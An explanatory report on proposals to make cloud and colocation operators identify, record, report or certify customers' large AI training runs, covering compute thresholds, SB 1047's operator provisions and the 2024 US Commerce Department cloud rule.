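# Certification duties of cloud providers and data-center operators for customers' AI training

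## Who is involved when AI is trained on rented computers?

A certification duty legally requires a computing supplier to sign a statement to a public authority about what a customer did with the supplier's machines. A signer who knowingly makes a false statement faces a penalty. Regulators already rely on private companies in similar ways. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) cites airlines, which must verify passengers' identities, and banks, which must keep records and act against illicit money. The idea has been extended to artificial intelligence because training a large model takes an enormous amount of computing, which the company training the model often rents.

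Training is the stage at which a model acquires its abilities. Software feeds the model text, images or other data, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the billions of numbers inside it to reduce that error slightly, repeating the process for weeks or months. The largest runs use tens of thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia, and with ordinary methods the chips have to be close together. A data center for them costs billions of dollars. The developer, meaning the company that trains the model, can avoid that cost by renting computers.

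A developer may contract with a cloud provider, a colocation provider or a reseller. A cloud provider owns or leases chips and rents out their use over a network, a service called infrastructure as a service (IaaS). The customer loads its own software remotely, and the contract can cover anything from a few chips for an afternoon to a whole campus for years. A colocation provider supplies floor space, electricity and cooling for machines that its customer owns. The word "operator" here covers both cloud and colocation providers. A reseller rents computing from an operator and rents it on to others, so the operator invoices the reseller and may have no record of the developer. The chip supplier sells the hardware and has no routine part in how it is used afterwards.

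Much of the interest in operators comes from the control they keep over the computers they rent out. A government can control the sale of chips, but Egan and Heim (2023) argue in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that nobody can call a chip back after export or control what its buyer does with it. A provider of rented computing, by contrast, can see how much each customer uses and can cut the customer off at any time.

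Some developers do not rent computers. The largest site in a directory of AI data centers kept by the research group Epoch AI is Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1,246 megawatts, and its owner, SpaceXAI, develops models itself. The next two largest are rented. Anthropic uses a 1,037-megawatt site in New Carlisle that Amazon owns, and OpenAI uses one in Abilene, Texas.

### GPT-6 Astra at Abilene

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. The company described the training run as its largest ever, on more than 100,000 GPUs at its "Stargate" site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Stargate is OpenAI's programme of giant data centers, but the software and cloud company Oracle owns the chips at the Abilene site, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. The same source puts the site's capacity in November 2026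 at roughly a million "H100-equivalents" (computing capacity expressed as a number of Nvidia's H100 chips) and its capital cost at $31.2 billion.

In a statement to investors dated November 20, 2026, Oracle confirmed that OpenAI trained the model at "our Abilene campus". Oracle called the model "Astra-6", but CNA's report, *Oracle says OpenAI infrastructure deal is fully funded after final capital raise*, uses its proper name. The mistake is harmless in a press release, but somebody would have had to check the name in a signed certificate.

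Oracle leases a building in Abilene from the data-center company Crusoe and rents the use of its chips there to OpenAI. This makes Crusoe something close to a colocation operator. In October 2024, Crusoe announced that it would design, build and operate a 206-megawatt facility at Abilene, and that an unnamed "Fortune 100 hyperscale tenant" (one of the very large cloud companies) had taken all of it on a long lease (Crusoe 2024). Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, noted that earlier reports had identified the tenant as Oracle. A year later, Crusoe (2025) announced that the first phase was running on Oracle's cloud. OpenAI is not Crusoe's tenant, even if people at the site know that it uses the machines.

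OpenAI seems to have rented for financial reasons. *OpenAI couldn't finance its data centers*, a Tom's Hardware article citing The Information, reports that the company spent much of 2025 trying to build its own data centers but found that lenders offered much better terms when a more creditworthy company such as Oracle signed the lease. Under a different arrangement in Milam County, Texas, SB Energy, an energy company in which OpenAI and the Japanese investor SoftBank hold stakes, will build and operate the campus. Epoch AI expects SoftBank to own the hardware, while OpenAI decides how the chips are grouped and connected, so a customer can apparently control a cluster's design without owning the hardware.

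No official needed to investigate whose training run took place in Abilene, because every company involved was proud of it. After the launch, Crusoe's chief executive called the town "the birthplace of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine with the full range of human abilities). A certification duty would be more useful when a customer prefers not to disclose its training.

### What each party knows

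The table sets out what each party learns simply by doing its job, with the Astra run as the example.

| Party | In the Astra run | Knows as a matter of course |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | OpenAI | The model, the training data, the purpose of the run and its total computation |
| Cloud provider | Oracle | The chips it supplied, the hours, the payments and the account holder |
| Colocation operator | Crusoe, as landlord | The space, the power supply and the network connections; its own tenant |
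| Reseller | None named | Its own customers' accounts and payments; what it rents from the operator |
| Chip supplier | Nvidia | The type and number of chips it sold, and the buyer |

Most proposals build on the cloud provider's role. Heim and colleagues argue that every provider holds billing information and basic technical data on how its hardware is running, and that this is probably enough to tell a large training run from other work and to estimate its size. They say that providers cannot currently verify finer details, such as whether the developer used a particular kind of data or ran a particular safety test, without direct access to the customer's code and data.

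### How the law counts computation

The law focuses on the size of a training run, measured as the total number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) from start to finish. A FLOP is one elementary step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, on the kind of number that computers use for decimals. A compute threshold is an amount of computation, or of computing capacity, above which a legal duty begins.

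The European Union's AI Act sets a training-compute threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). Above it, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses a systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but may try to rebut the presumption. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26 and takes effect in January 2027. All three laws place these duties on the developer, and none requires the data-center operator to vouch for the amount of compute used.

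An H100 can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second on the 16-bit numbers common in training. A hundred thousand of them at full speed would pass the European threshold in about 28 hours and the Californian one in under twelve days. Real runs reach only a fraction of peak speed, so they take longer. Total computation depends on how long the chips run as well as how many there are, and OpenAI's figure of "more than 100,000 GPUs" doesn't include a duration.

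Public counts of the chips used in training can be ambiguous. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote after the launch that OpenAI had used more than 100,000 chips in "NVLink72" racks, each of which holds 72 GPUs. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) pointed out that a reader could take this to mean 100,000 racks, or 7.2 million GPUs. He almost certainly meant 100,000 GPUs, or about 1,400 racks. Anyone drafting a certification form for executives to sign should watch for the same ambiguity, which here could inflate the count by a factor of 72.

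Egan and Heim want a threshold set in total operations because cloud providers already bill by the chip-hour, and chip-hours can be converted into operations, though how accurately is a separate question. They also want the government to review the threshold regularly, since developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computation. US export controls use a different measure, total processing performance (TPP), which rates a chip's speed. TPP is the chip's peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on.

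### Checking, recording, reporting, certifying

Discussions of operators' duties often run four separate things together. It helps to imagine that a law applied all of them to Oracle.

Oracle would first have to establish who its customer is, who owns that customer and what it wants the machines for. Banks developed this practice, called "know your customer" (KYC). In Egan and Heim's proposal, the customer gets no access to large amounts of computing until the check is done. The check happens mostly at the start of the relationship and provides no information about the training run itself. Oracle would then store records of chip-hours and invoices for a set period. These records might never leave the company. Heim and colleagues think that in many cases they should stay there until an authority has legal grounds to ask for them, but that a regulator might require reports of very large training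 runs without a specific request. Reporting means sending information to the authority. Certifying means that a named person signs a statement that certain facts are true.

The penalty for lying is only part of the difference between a report and a certificate. In the United States, knowingly and wilfully lying to a federal agency about a material point is a crime under section 1001 of the federal criminal code, whether or not the statement is signed.

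The larger difference between a report and a certificate is who has to reach the conclusion. Suppose Oracle's billing system showed that one customer had rented 100,000 chips for sixty days. A report containing those two numbers and the customer's name would be complete and honest, and the authority could draw its own conclusions. To sign a certificate, an executive would have to assert something further, for instance that the customer's training run had stayed below 10^26 operations, and be able to explain afterwards why it was reasonable to believe that. The executive would therefore need to know whether the chips were training one model or several, and whether the customer had rented more chips elsewhere. The executive could avoid these questions by certifying only what the billing system shows, but the certificate would then add little to the report beyond the name of a responsible person.

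### The informed party and the disinterested one

A developer such as OpenAI is the obvious party to certify a training run because it knows what it trained better than anyone could infer from invoices. But a developer that crosses a threshold takes on duties that take money and time and may expose its plans. Heim and colleagues observe that governments depend on developers' own accounts just when developers have growing reasons to obscure them. A data-center operator has less to hide, since it gets paid for the chips whether or not the customer declares the run. However, it mainly knows the size of the run and who the customer is, and very little about what the model can do or how carefully anyone tested it.

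The central difficulty is that an operator knows the size of a training run and who the customer is, but little about the model. Certification could still be useful, because a compute threshold concerns size and identity. An operator's statement could help check a developer's claim to have stayed under 10^26 operations. It would provide almost no evidence that the model is safe, and if a law required operators to certify safety, they would either refuse or sign without any basis.

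The phrase "less to hide" needs qualification, because some operators have a financial stake in the developers they host. Oracle and OpenAI plan to develop a further 4.5 gigawatts of data centers together, and Tom's Hardware reports that they share the risk of cost overruns. Oracle's investors have watched its exposure to OpenAI so closely that the company felt obliged to declare the contract fully funded. An operator in that position would be reluctant to certify something that halted its customer's next run. Nvidia, which is a supplier rather than an operator here, invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February 2026 and holds $99 billion in shares of its own customers, by The Next Web's figures. Developers can also invest in operators, as OpenAI did when it put $500 million into the company that will operate its Milam County campus. Some operators also compete with the developers they host.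 Google rents computing to Anthropic while training its own Gemini models, which gives Google a reason to be strict and Anthropic a reason to tell it as little as possible.

When a developer owns its machines, as SpaceXAI does at Memphis, there is no outside operator to ask. Heim and colleagues would apply the same rules to such companies so that none could avoid them by calling its usage internal. The records would then exist, but any certificate about them would come from the company that did the training.

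## Who has proposed that operators answer for their customers' training?

Microsoft, one of the largest operators, was among the first to propose rules for operators. Its paper *Governing AI* appeared in May 2023, a week after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress to license the most capable AI models. Microsoft rents out computing through its Azure cloud and had built a supercomputer in Iowa for OpenAI's exclusive use. The company endorsed licenses for developers and argued that a government could not enforce them well without also licensing the data centers.

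To get a licence, an operator would have to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and perhaps compliance with export controls. It would then have to protect the models it hosted from attack, help enforce export rules, and be able to step in if an AI system running something like a power grid went wrong. Microsoft mentioned customers' training only briefly. It thought operators could help a regulator confirm that developers held the right licences, and said "one possible approach" was for operators to report "substantial uses of compute that are consistent with large training runs", which the regulator could investigate.

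Microsoft borrowed the phrase "know your customer" from banking but applied much of it to matters other than customers' training. A developer would have to "know the cloud" on which it ran its model, and for sensitive uses the cloud provider would have to know who was using the finished model. Microsoft proposed no number for the threshold. It called computation the best measure available but said it was unlikely to last because algorithms keep improving, and it wanted governments to replace it with a test of what a model can do. No one at the data center would have to sign anything about a customer. Elsewhere in the plan, companies selling critical AI systems to the US government would "self-attest" to their own compliance with a federal framework for managing AI risk.

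By September 2023 the White House was considering an order that would make cloud companies disclose large purchases of computing power, according to the news site Semafor. OpenAI and the RAND Corporation, a think tank, had been pressing for something similar.

### A threshold and a list of warning signs

Egan and Heim worked the idea out in detail that October. They set the initial threshold at the amount of computation used to train the then-leading models, GPT-4 and Claude 2. GPT-4 had cost an estimated $50 million to train, so they expected the rule to cover only a handful of models at first and more each year as training runs grew. The duties would apply to cloud providers with enough chips to exceed the threshold, and possibly to large companies that use their own chips.

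A provider would have to collect proof of incorporation, lists of directors and board members, and the home addresses, birth dates and identity numbers of key staff and "beneficial owners" (people who substantially control a company or own at least a quarter of it). It would check these against government registries, ask what the computing was for, and look into anyone the customer was subletting it to. Afterwards it would watch for changes, such as a customer who had rented chips to run a finished model but seemed to be training one. Providers would also share information with each other to catch customers who split a project between them. Competitors who share customer information risk breaking antitrust law, so Egan and Heim wanted the US government to publish guidance on what it would allow.

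Most of this would stay in the provider's files. The provider would report a customer to the government only if the customer matched a "high-risk" profile. Several of the suggested warning signs concern foreign adversaries: a place on a US sanctions list, a board with strong ties to a country of concern, or large flows of data to one. The list also includes unclear funding and any request for much more computation than developers typically use for the most advanced models. A respectable American company would show that last sign whenever it tried to advance the frontier. OpenAI called the Astra run its largest ever, so Oracle might well have had to report it without suspecting anything.

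The reports would go to a new unit in the Commerce Department, which could order a provider to pause or end a customer's access. Egan and Heim also suggested fines, spot checks and rewards for whistleblowers. They thought a president could set up most of this by executive order, perhaps by building on a 2021 order directing the department to make cloud companies identify their customers. Extending the scheme to companies that train on their own machines would probably require new legal authority.

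No executive signs anything in this scheme either. The provider could ask customers to state their plans, although Egan and Heim admitted that such statements are hard to check. If the government made AI companies' voluntary safety commitments compulsory, a provider might also have to get a customer's confirmation that it had followed them before handing over the chips. A certification duty would instead require the provider to vouch for the customer to the government.

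### Checking what customers declare

In March 2024, Heim and colleagues, including Egan, proposed a wider job for operators, with four roles. As a *securer*, the provider protects the model and the developer's other secrets from theft. As a *record keeper*, it stores information about who used how much computing. As a *verifier*, it checks customers' identities and some of their claims about what they are doing. As an *enforcer*, it restricts or cuts off customers who break the rules. They treated reporting as separate because a provider can do each of these jobs without routinely sending anything to the government.

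Verification comes closest to certification. Suppose a law makes developers notify the government before training a model with more than a set amount of computation. A customer rents enough chips to do so, but tells the provider that it is training several smaller models. The provider checks this claim against its own measurements and flags the case for investigation if they don't match. Heim and colleagues thought occasional checks might be enough for less risky customers, much as tax authorities audit only some returns.

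The provider in their proposal reaches a conclusion about the customer, which is more than passing on an invoice, but it reports to the regulator only when something looks wrong. To issue a certificate, the provider would have to vouch for the customer when everything looked fine. That is harder, because one inconsistency is enough to justify a flag, whereas a truthful assurance has to rule out the explanations that the provider's measurements would miss.

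A provider acting as enforcer could slow a customer's access, shut down one job, or withhold chips until the customer proved that it had notified the government, all without closing the account. Heim and colleagues added that providers could also write conditions on AI development into their terms of service, which they can enforce without waiting for a law.

Heim and colleagues took their threshold, 10^26 operations, from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. That order told the Commerce Department to make US cloud providers identify foreign customers and report those customers' largest training runs, and the department proposed a rule for this in January 2024. American developers were to report their own runs. Heim and colleagues argued that the government would have no independent way to check the American reports, so they wanted providers to keep the same records on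 domestic developers. President Trump revoked the order they meant to build on in January 2025. They had described their work as a conceptual model and said that parts of it needed more study before adoption.

### Section 22604 of California's SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (SB 1047, 2024) came much closer to becoming law. Most of it dealt with developers, but Section 22604 set duties for anyone who "operates a computing cluster". An analysis for a California Assembly committee described these duties as "know your customer" requirements.

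The section covered a cluster only if its machines were linked by networking faster than 100 gigabits a second and could together perform at least 10^20 operations a second at their theoretical maximum. That is about 100,000 H100s, counting the 16-bit operations common in training. However, the bill did not specify the precision of the operations, and an H100 can perform roughly twice as many 8-bit operations a second, so an operator with 50,000 of them might have needed legal advice on whether it was running a "computing cluster".

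The definition also left out some clusters that a customer could have used to train a model covered by the bill. Heim and colleagues estimated that a training run of 10^26 operations would take around 60,000 H100s 90 days. On the 16-bit count, a company that rented out exactly that many chips would have had no duties under the bill. Executive Order 14110 used the definition's same two figures to decide which clusters their owners had to report, and Heim and colleagues acknowledged that it would miss some clusters capable of training frontier models.

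A covered operator's duties would have begun when a customer used enough computing to train a "covered model". This meant a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, or one fine-tuned from such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the number of operations. The duties would have applied even if the customer trained nothing, so a company that rented 100,000 chips to run a chatbot would have had to answer the same questions.

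The operator had to adopt written policies for obtaining the customer's identity, its business purpose, its means of payment (including the bank, card or cryptocurrency wallet), and the email address and telephone details used to verify its identity. The operator also had to "assess" whether the customer intended to train a covered model, and to do so again each time a returning customer used that much computing. It had to log the internet addresses from which the customer connected, with dates and times. It had to keep records of all these steps for seven years, and the state's Attorney General could ask for them at any time.

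This is the only part of section 22604 that required an operator to form a view about training, and only about what the customer intended. The section did not require the operator to find out afterwards what the customer had done. If a customer said it planned to run weather simulations and the operator reasonably believed it, the operator had apparently met its duty, whatever the customer then ran on the chips.

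The operator also had to be able to promptly shut down any machines that a customer was using to train or run models. The section did not say when the operator had to use this capability, and the Attorney General would probably have had to ask a court to order a shutdown. The bill defined a computing cluster but not what it means to operate one, so it is also unclear which company would have had this duty at a site such as Abilene, where Crusoe runs the building and Oracle runs the chips.

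SB 1047 did include signatures, but not from operators:

| Party | What it owed | Who had to sign | Highest civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | A yearly statement of compliance, sent to the Attorney General | The chief technology officer or someone more senior | For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat, 10% of the cost of the training computation, then 30% for later ones |
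| Auditor | A yearly report on the developer | The lead auditor | The same scale as for operators |
| Operator | Written policies, and records on request | Nobody | $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for later ones, $10 million in total for related violations |

The officer who signed for the developer had to assess the harm that the model could cause and the risk that the company's safety plan would fail to prevent it. The statement also had to describe how the officer had checked that the company was complying, including the documents reviewed, the tests performed, and any outsiders the officer had relied on. An earlier draft, available from the legislation tracker Plural Policy, went further and would have required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. It would have required operators only to have written policies, with no signed certification.

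Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, and CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) records it as failed.

### What the enacted laws left out

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed another bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) describes the new law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as putting guardrails on the development of frontier models. Neither this law nor New York's RAISE Act has a counterpart to section 22604.

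The European Union's AI Act places its duties on "providers", and it defines the provider of a model as the company that develops it and puts it on the market. A cloud provider that only rents out the computers has no duty under the Act to identify a customer who trains a large model on them, or to report the run. Oracle would therefore have no duties under any of these three laws for renting chips to OpenAI, although OpenAI would have many.

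Legislators have thus accepted the compute threshold but have so far been unwilling to make operators help enforce it. This is only weak evidence that they oppose operator duties, because SB 1047 failed as a whole and its sponsors fought mostly over developers' liability, so support for the operator provision was never properly tested on its own.

No published proposal appears to require an operator's executive to personally certify a customer's training under threat of criminal penalty. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have required providers to certify only their own procedures for identifying customers. A duty to certify customers' training is best understood as a combination of two existing ideas. It would take the operator, the threshold and the records from know-your-customer proposals, and the named officer and the signature from rules for developers, such as the one in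 SB 1047.

Officer certification fits operators less well than developers. A developer's officer can question the people who trained the model, but an operator's officer can question only the operator's own staff and would have to get much of the remaining information from the customer, the party the certificate is supposed to check. A criminal penalty makes this more awkward, because the officer could face charges over facts the customer controls. SB 1047's early draft threatened developers with perjury charges over facts within their own control.

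### Are operators a good place to check?

Much of the case for making operators responsible is that there are few of them. Egan and Heim expected their scheme to affect a small number of customers at a small number of American companies, and named Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, Amazon and Oracle as examples of providers. These firms have lawyers and can afford to run the checks. Heim and colleagues added that each provider typically serves several AI companies, so a regulator could reach many developers through a few firms. There are far fewer such providers than banks, which already do this kind of work.

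This argument is weaker than it appears. If only a handful of companies train frontier models, a government can regulate them directly, as California, New York and the EU have more or less done. The operator matters most when a developer does not report a training run or understates its size. But a developer with something to hide would be unlikely to rent from Microsoft. It would look for a smaller company or a reseller, and the regulator would then need the cooperation of firms that a scheme built around five giant providers leaves out.

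The better argument is that operators already hold the data in their billing records, and Egan and Heim pointed out that using those records does not require reading the customer's code. Operators can also ask questions early, because renting thousands of scarce chips takes planning and a contract worth tens of millions of dollars usually involves a sales team. Egan and Heim proposed that providers set warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold, and cut off any customer who reaches it without having completed the checks.

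All of this depends on computation remaining a good guide to which models matter. Semafor's reporter thought it would not, because better algorithms were quickly reducing the computation needed for a powerful model, and any threshold the Commerce Department chose could be out of date by the time it took effect. The government would then need other signs of danger, and cloud companies would have to "extensively spy on their customers" to find them. Egan and Heim had anticipated this, so they asked for regular reviews of the threshold.

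Governments have a poor record of reviewing the threshold regularly. Biden's 2023 order set it at 10^26 operations, and the California and New York laws still use that number. If governments won't update it, they will eventually have to choose between a simple check that misses important models and an intrusive one that customers will hate. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher at Princeton, told Semafor that the simple check was already missing a lot. Facial recognition has done harm with far less computation than a large language model takes. This is a fair criticism of compute thresholds as a general approach to AI, but it applies less to a rule that only aims to find the largest training runs.

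Semafor also raised the problem of conflicts of interest. Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI, and if a start-up rented computers from Azure to build a competitor to ChatGPT, Microsoft would have had to report it to the US government. Heim and colleagues acknowledged that regulators were already looking into such relationships, but expected their proposals to have little effect on competition because they would apply to so few companies. That answers a worry about the burden on small firms, but does little for the start-up, which is the kind of customer the rules would apply to.

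Microsoft would learn nothing new from the report itself, since it already has the invoices. But a know-your-customer law would give a cloud provider a legal reason to ask a competitor what it was building, and a certification duty would give it a reason to keep asking until it was sure. A legislature could limit what the provider learns by having sensitive answers go straight to the government, but the provider would then know too little to certify much.

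Screening customers can also be expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial companies spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in the United States in 2022. The US Treasury's financial-crimes unit requested another $229 million for 2024. Operators would pay much less, because banks screen millions of ordinary people, while a cloud provider would screen a few companies that each spend tens of millions of dollars. Lost business may cost operators more than the screening. Egan and Heim warn that if the United States acted alone, the customers who cared most about privacy might move to countries with looser rules, which would also reduce what the American government could see.

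A cheap scheme can also fail because nobody takes it seriously. Egan and Heim recount that for more than a decade after the United States began requiring banks to report large cash transactions, regulators hardly enforced the rule and banks hardly complied. In 1985 the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, and reporting rose sharply. Customers also became more evasive, and some split their deposits to stay under the $10,000 threshold. SB 1047 would have fined an operator at most $50,000 for a first violation, even if its customer was spending more than $100 million.

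## What would the 2024 US cloud proposal have made providers certify?

On January 29, 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers certify their procedures for identifying foreign customers and report those customers' largest training runs. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, set out the plan in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The plan came closer to a certification duty than SB 1047 or the earlier proposals, which would not have made operators certify anything.

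The emergency in the title was hacking by foreign attackers who rent American servers and move to other servers before investigators can identify them. Some rent through foreign resellers, who may not know who their customers are either. On January 19, 2021, the day before he left office, President Trump ordered the department, in Executive Order 13984, to propose rules making cloud providers verify foreign customers' identities. The department invited comments that September and received 21. It had still not proposed a rule in October 2023, when President Biden ordered it, in Executive Order 14110, to collect reports on foreign customers' training runs as well. It answered both orders with a single proposal.

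The duties would have applied to any American person or company that rented out computing, including American resellers, but not to American providers' foreign subsidiaries. Once a provider had confirmed that a customer and all its beneficial owners were American, it would have had no further duties for that account. Oracle would presumably have had to confirm only that OpenAI was an American company, and the department would have learned nothing about the Astra run.

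### Identifying the customer

Every provider would have had to write and follow a Customer Identification Program (CIP), procedures for finding out who its customers were. Banks have had to meet similar requirements since 2003, according to Mondaq's *Department Of Commerce Seeks Comment On Proposed CIP Requirement* (2024).

Before opening an account for a foreign customer, the provider would have had to collect the customer's name, address, means of payment, email address and telephone number. It would also have had to record the IP addresses from which the customer used the account, and collect the same kind of information about beneficial owners. The department left out national identity numbers because it thought checking them would be a heavy and unnecessary burden.

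The proposal would have let the provider check these details against documents or in some other way, as long as it formed a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. The provider's program would have had to explain when it would refuse an account, restrict one during checks, or close one if the checks failed. The provider would also have had to keep the records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. These requirements did not cover what the customer ran on the machines.

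A provider could have sought an exemption by setting up a program to detect and deter abuse of its services. With the exemption, it would not have needed the identification program or the certification form, but it would still have had to report training runs.

### The certification form and its annual renewal

Section 7.304 of the proposed rule, which covers certification, would have required each provider to send the Department of Commerce a form describing how it verified customers, tracked changes in their ownership, and detected malicious activity. Providers would also have had to state on the form how many customers and staff they had, list their foreign resellers, and give details of any foreign accounts whose holders they had failed to verify. The rule's text is available in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, as *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024).

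The certification's two AI items would have required providers to describe their procedures for identifying when a foreign customer was renting computers to train a large model, and their tools for detecting such training runs.

The attestation at the end of the form covered much less than the description. The provider would have attested that its written CIP met the standards in section 7.302, which deals with identity checks and does not mention training. A provider with no way to detect a training run could apparently have said so on the form and still made the attestation truthfully. The department might then have recommended improvements or asked for an audit. The provider could not have claimed a detection system it lacked, because the proposed rule prohibited false or misleading statements.

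Every year the provider had to update the form and attest to six more things:

- It had reviewed its CIP.
- It had updated the CIP for changes in its services.
- It had updated the CIP for changes in the threats it faced.
- It had ensured that the CIP complied with the rules.
- It had counted the times it failed to verify a customer.
- It had recorded how it resolved each of those cases.

A manager could check whether all six statements were true without speaking to any customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that the yearly review and certification would take 8 to 24 hours. It expected two officials to spend ten hours each reviewing every notification.

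The form required the name, title, email address and telephone number of a "Primary Contact" who managed the CIP and could be fairly junior. It did not require an executive's signature, whereas SB 1047 would have required a senior officer to sign for the developer. The Commerce proposal mentioned senior management only in its exemption procedure, which required a board or senior manager to approve the alternative program.

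### Reports on customers' training runs

Section 7.308 would have required a separate report in which providers vouched for facts about their customers. They would have had to report any transaction by or for a foreign person that resulted, or could result, in the training of a large AI model that might be useful for malicious cyber activity. The proposed text contains no compute threshold, but the department planned to publish technical conditions later and said that they might include an amount of computation.

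The duty depended on the provider's "knowledge" of the transaction. The department defined this much as its export regulations do, to include awareness that something is highly probable. Officials could infer such awareness if a provider deliberately avoided the facts, for example by refusing to look at its own invoices. The definition does not seem to have required providers to search customers' machines.

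The department gave four examples of transactions that a provider would have to report. In one, a foreign company contracts to train a qualifying model on an American provider's computers. In another, an American company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in credits for its own computers, with reason to believe the foreign company will use them to train such a model. In the third, a contract to train a smaller model could become reportable if the plans changed after training began. In the last, an American company trains a model for a foreign client on machines housed in someone else's data center. The company doing the training has to report it, but the example gives the data center's owner no duty, so a colocation operator in Crusoe's position would probably have had nothing to file.

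Under the proposal, the provider had 15 days to report after the transaction or after learning of it. The report had to identify the customer and its ultimate owner, with contact and payment details, and give the training run's estimated number of operations, expected start and end dates, and type of chip. It also had to describe how the trained model's weights (the numbers the model learns in training) would be protected, and any security breaches in the past four years that had exposed weights or source code. The department could ask further questions on national-security grounds, and the provider would have 15 days to answer.

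The proposal would have required whoever filed the report to certify that it was "true, correct, and complete", without a qualification such as "to the best of my knowledge". Providers would therefore have certified information about their customers as well as their own procedures. A provider could take the type of chip from its own records and estimate the computation from them, but would usually have to ask the customer about its security history. The department estimated that each report would take 20 minutes on average, which seems optimistic if the provider must certify four years of another company's security incidents.

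The provider would have certified only the runs it reported. It would not have had to certify that no other customer had trained a large model. If the department received no report, there might have been no run, or the provider might have missed one.

### Penalties

The maximum civil penalty was $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. For a training contract worth $100 million, the maximum would have been $200 million, compared with $50,000 for an operator's first violation under SB 1047. A wilful violation was a crime punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. The proposal also included a warning that lying to a federal agency carries up to five years in prison under section 1001 of the criminal code.

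These penalties covered late, missing and false filings, as well as providers that kept dealing with a reseller that had no identification program. Statements to the department remained in effect until the provider corrected them, so a provider could be liable for a description that was accurate when filed but had since become outdated. A provider that discovered a training report had been wrong from the start had 15 days to correct it.

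### A customer who rents through a reseller

Suppose a Brazilian developer rents 60,000 H100s for three months, roughly what Heim and colleagues thought a training run of 10^26 operations would require. The developer rents them from a reseller in Singapore, which rents them from an American cloud provider. If the model met the department's technical conditions, the parties would have had to produce the following documents.

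| Party | Documents about identity | Documents about the training run |
|---|---|---|
| Brazilian developer | Identity and ownership details, given to the reseller | None required by the rule, though the reseller would need to ask it for information |
| Singaporean reseller | A written CIP, and the information for its yearly certification form, given to the provider | A report to the provider within 15 days |
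| American cloud provider | Its own certification form and the reseller's, sent to the department each year | The reseller's report, sent on to the department within 30 days of the transaction |
| Owner of the building, if separate | None | None |

A foreign reseller would have done most of the compliance work, but the American provider would have had to make sure it did. If the provider found that the reseller was not reporting training runs, it would have had to ask for written proof of a remedy and suspend service if it received none. If the provider knew that the reseller had not fixed a problem with its CIP, it would have had 30 days to end the relationship. An American reseller would have counted as a provider and reported to the department directly.

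The deadlines can conflict. If the developer rents the chips on March 1 and the reseller discovers in mid-April that the developer is using them for training, the reseller has 15 days from that discovery to report to the provider. But the provider must forward the report within 30 days of the transaction, a deadline that passed on March 31. The department presumably meant 30 days from the discovery.

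The provider might also notice the run before the reseller reports it, since 60,000 chips working continuously for weeks are hard to overlook. If it became aware of a high probability that a foreign customer was training a large model, it would have to file its own report with the department, possibly without knowing the developer's name. Even if the reseller reported promptly, the provider would apparently have to certify the truth of a document about a company it had never dealt with.

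### Industry objections

The comment period closed on April 29, 2024. Voci (2024) submitted comments for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby whose members include large cloud companies. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents cloud providers, data centers, web hosts and domain registrars, asked the department to withdraw the proposal.

The Coalition's complaint about scope was largely justified. The proposal covered any service on which a customer could run software that was "not predefined", but did not define "predefined". The Coalition feared this would include blogging platforms and cloud storage. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms, while the Coalition pointed to a census category with more than 17,000. The department had deliberately chosen a broad definition, and named services such as content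 delivery networks, which store copies of web pages close to their readers. Few of these companies could have hosted a large training run, but any the rule covered would still have had to describe how they detected one.

The Coalition also argued that a provider could not know which customers were foreign without checking all of them. The proposal's text largely supports this, because providers would have had to exercise "reasonable due diligence" over anyone who claimed to be American. It does not list steps that would meet that standard.

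The Coalition objected that almost any AI model could help someone commit a cyberattack, so a provider could not tell which training transactions to report. The department had already promised technical conditions to address this problem, but it planned to issue them as "interpretive rules", which the Coalition expected it to do without first inviting public comment.

Voci proposed a narrower trigger. A provider would report a foreign customer only if the customer used a set amount of computation, such as 10^26 operations, on export-controlled chips within a limited period, such as three months. The report would state only how much computation the customer used and on what type of hardware. Voci wanted the time limit so that providers wouldn't report customers who reached the total slowly while doing other work. The limit would also have made the rule easy to evade. A developer that used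 30,000 H100s for six months instead of 60,000 for three would do the same computation but stay under the threshold in any three-month period.

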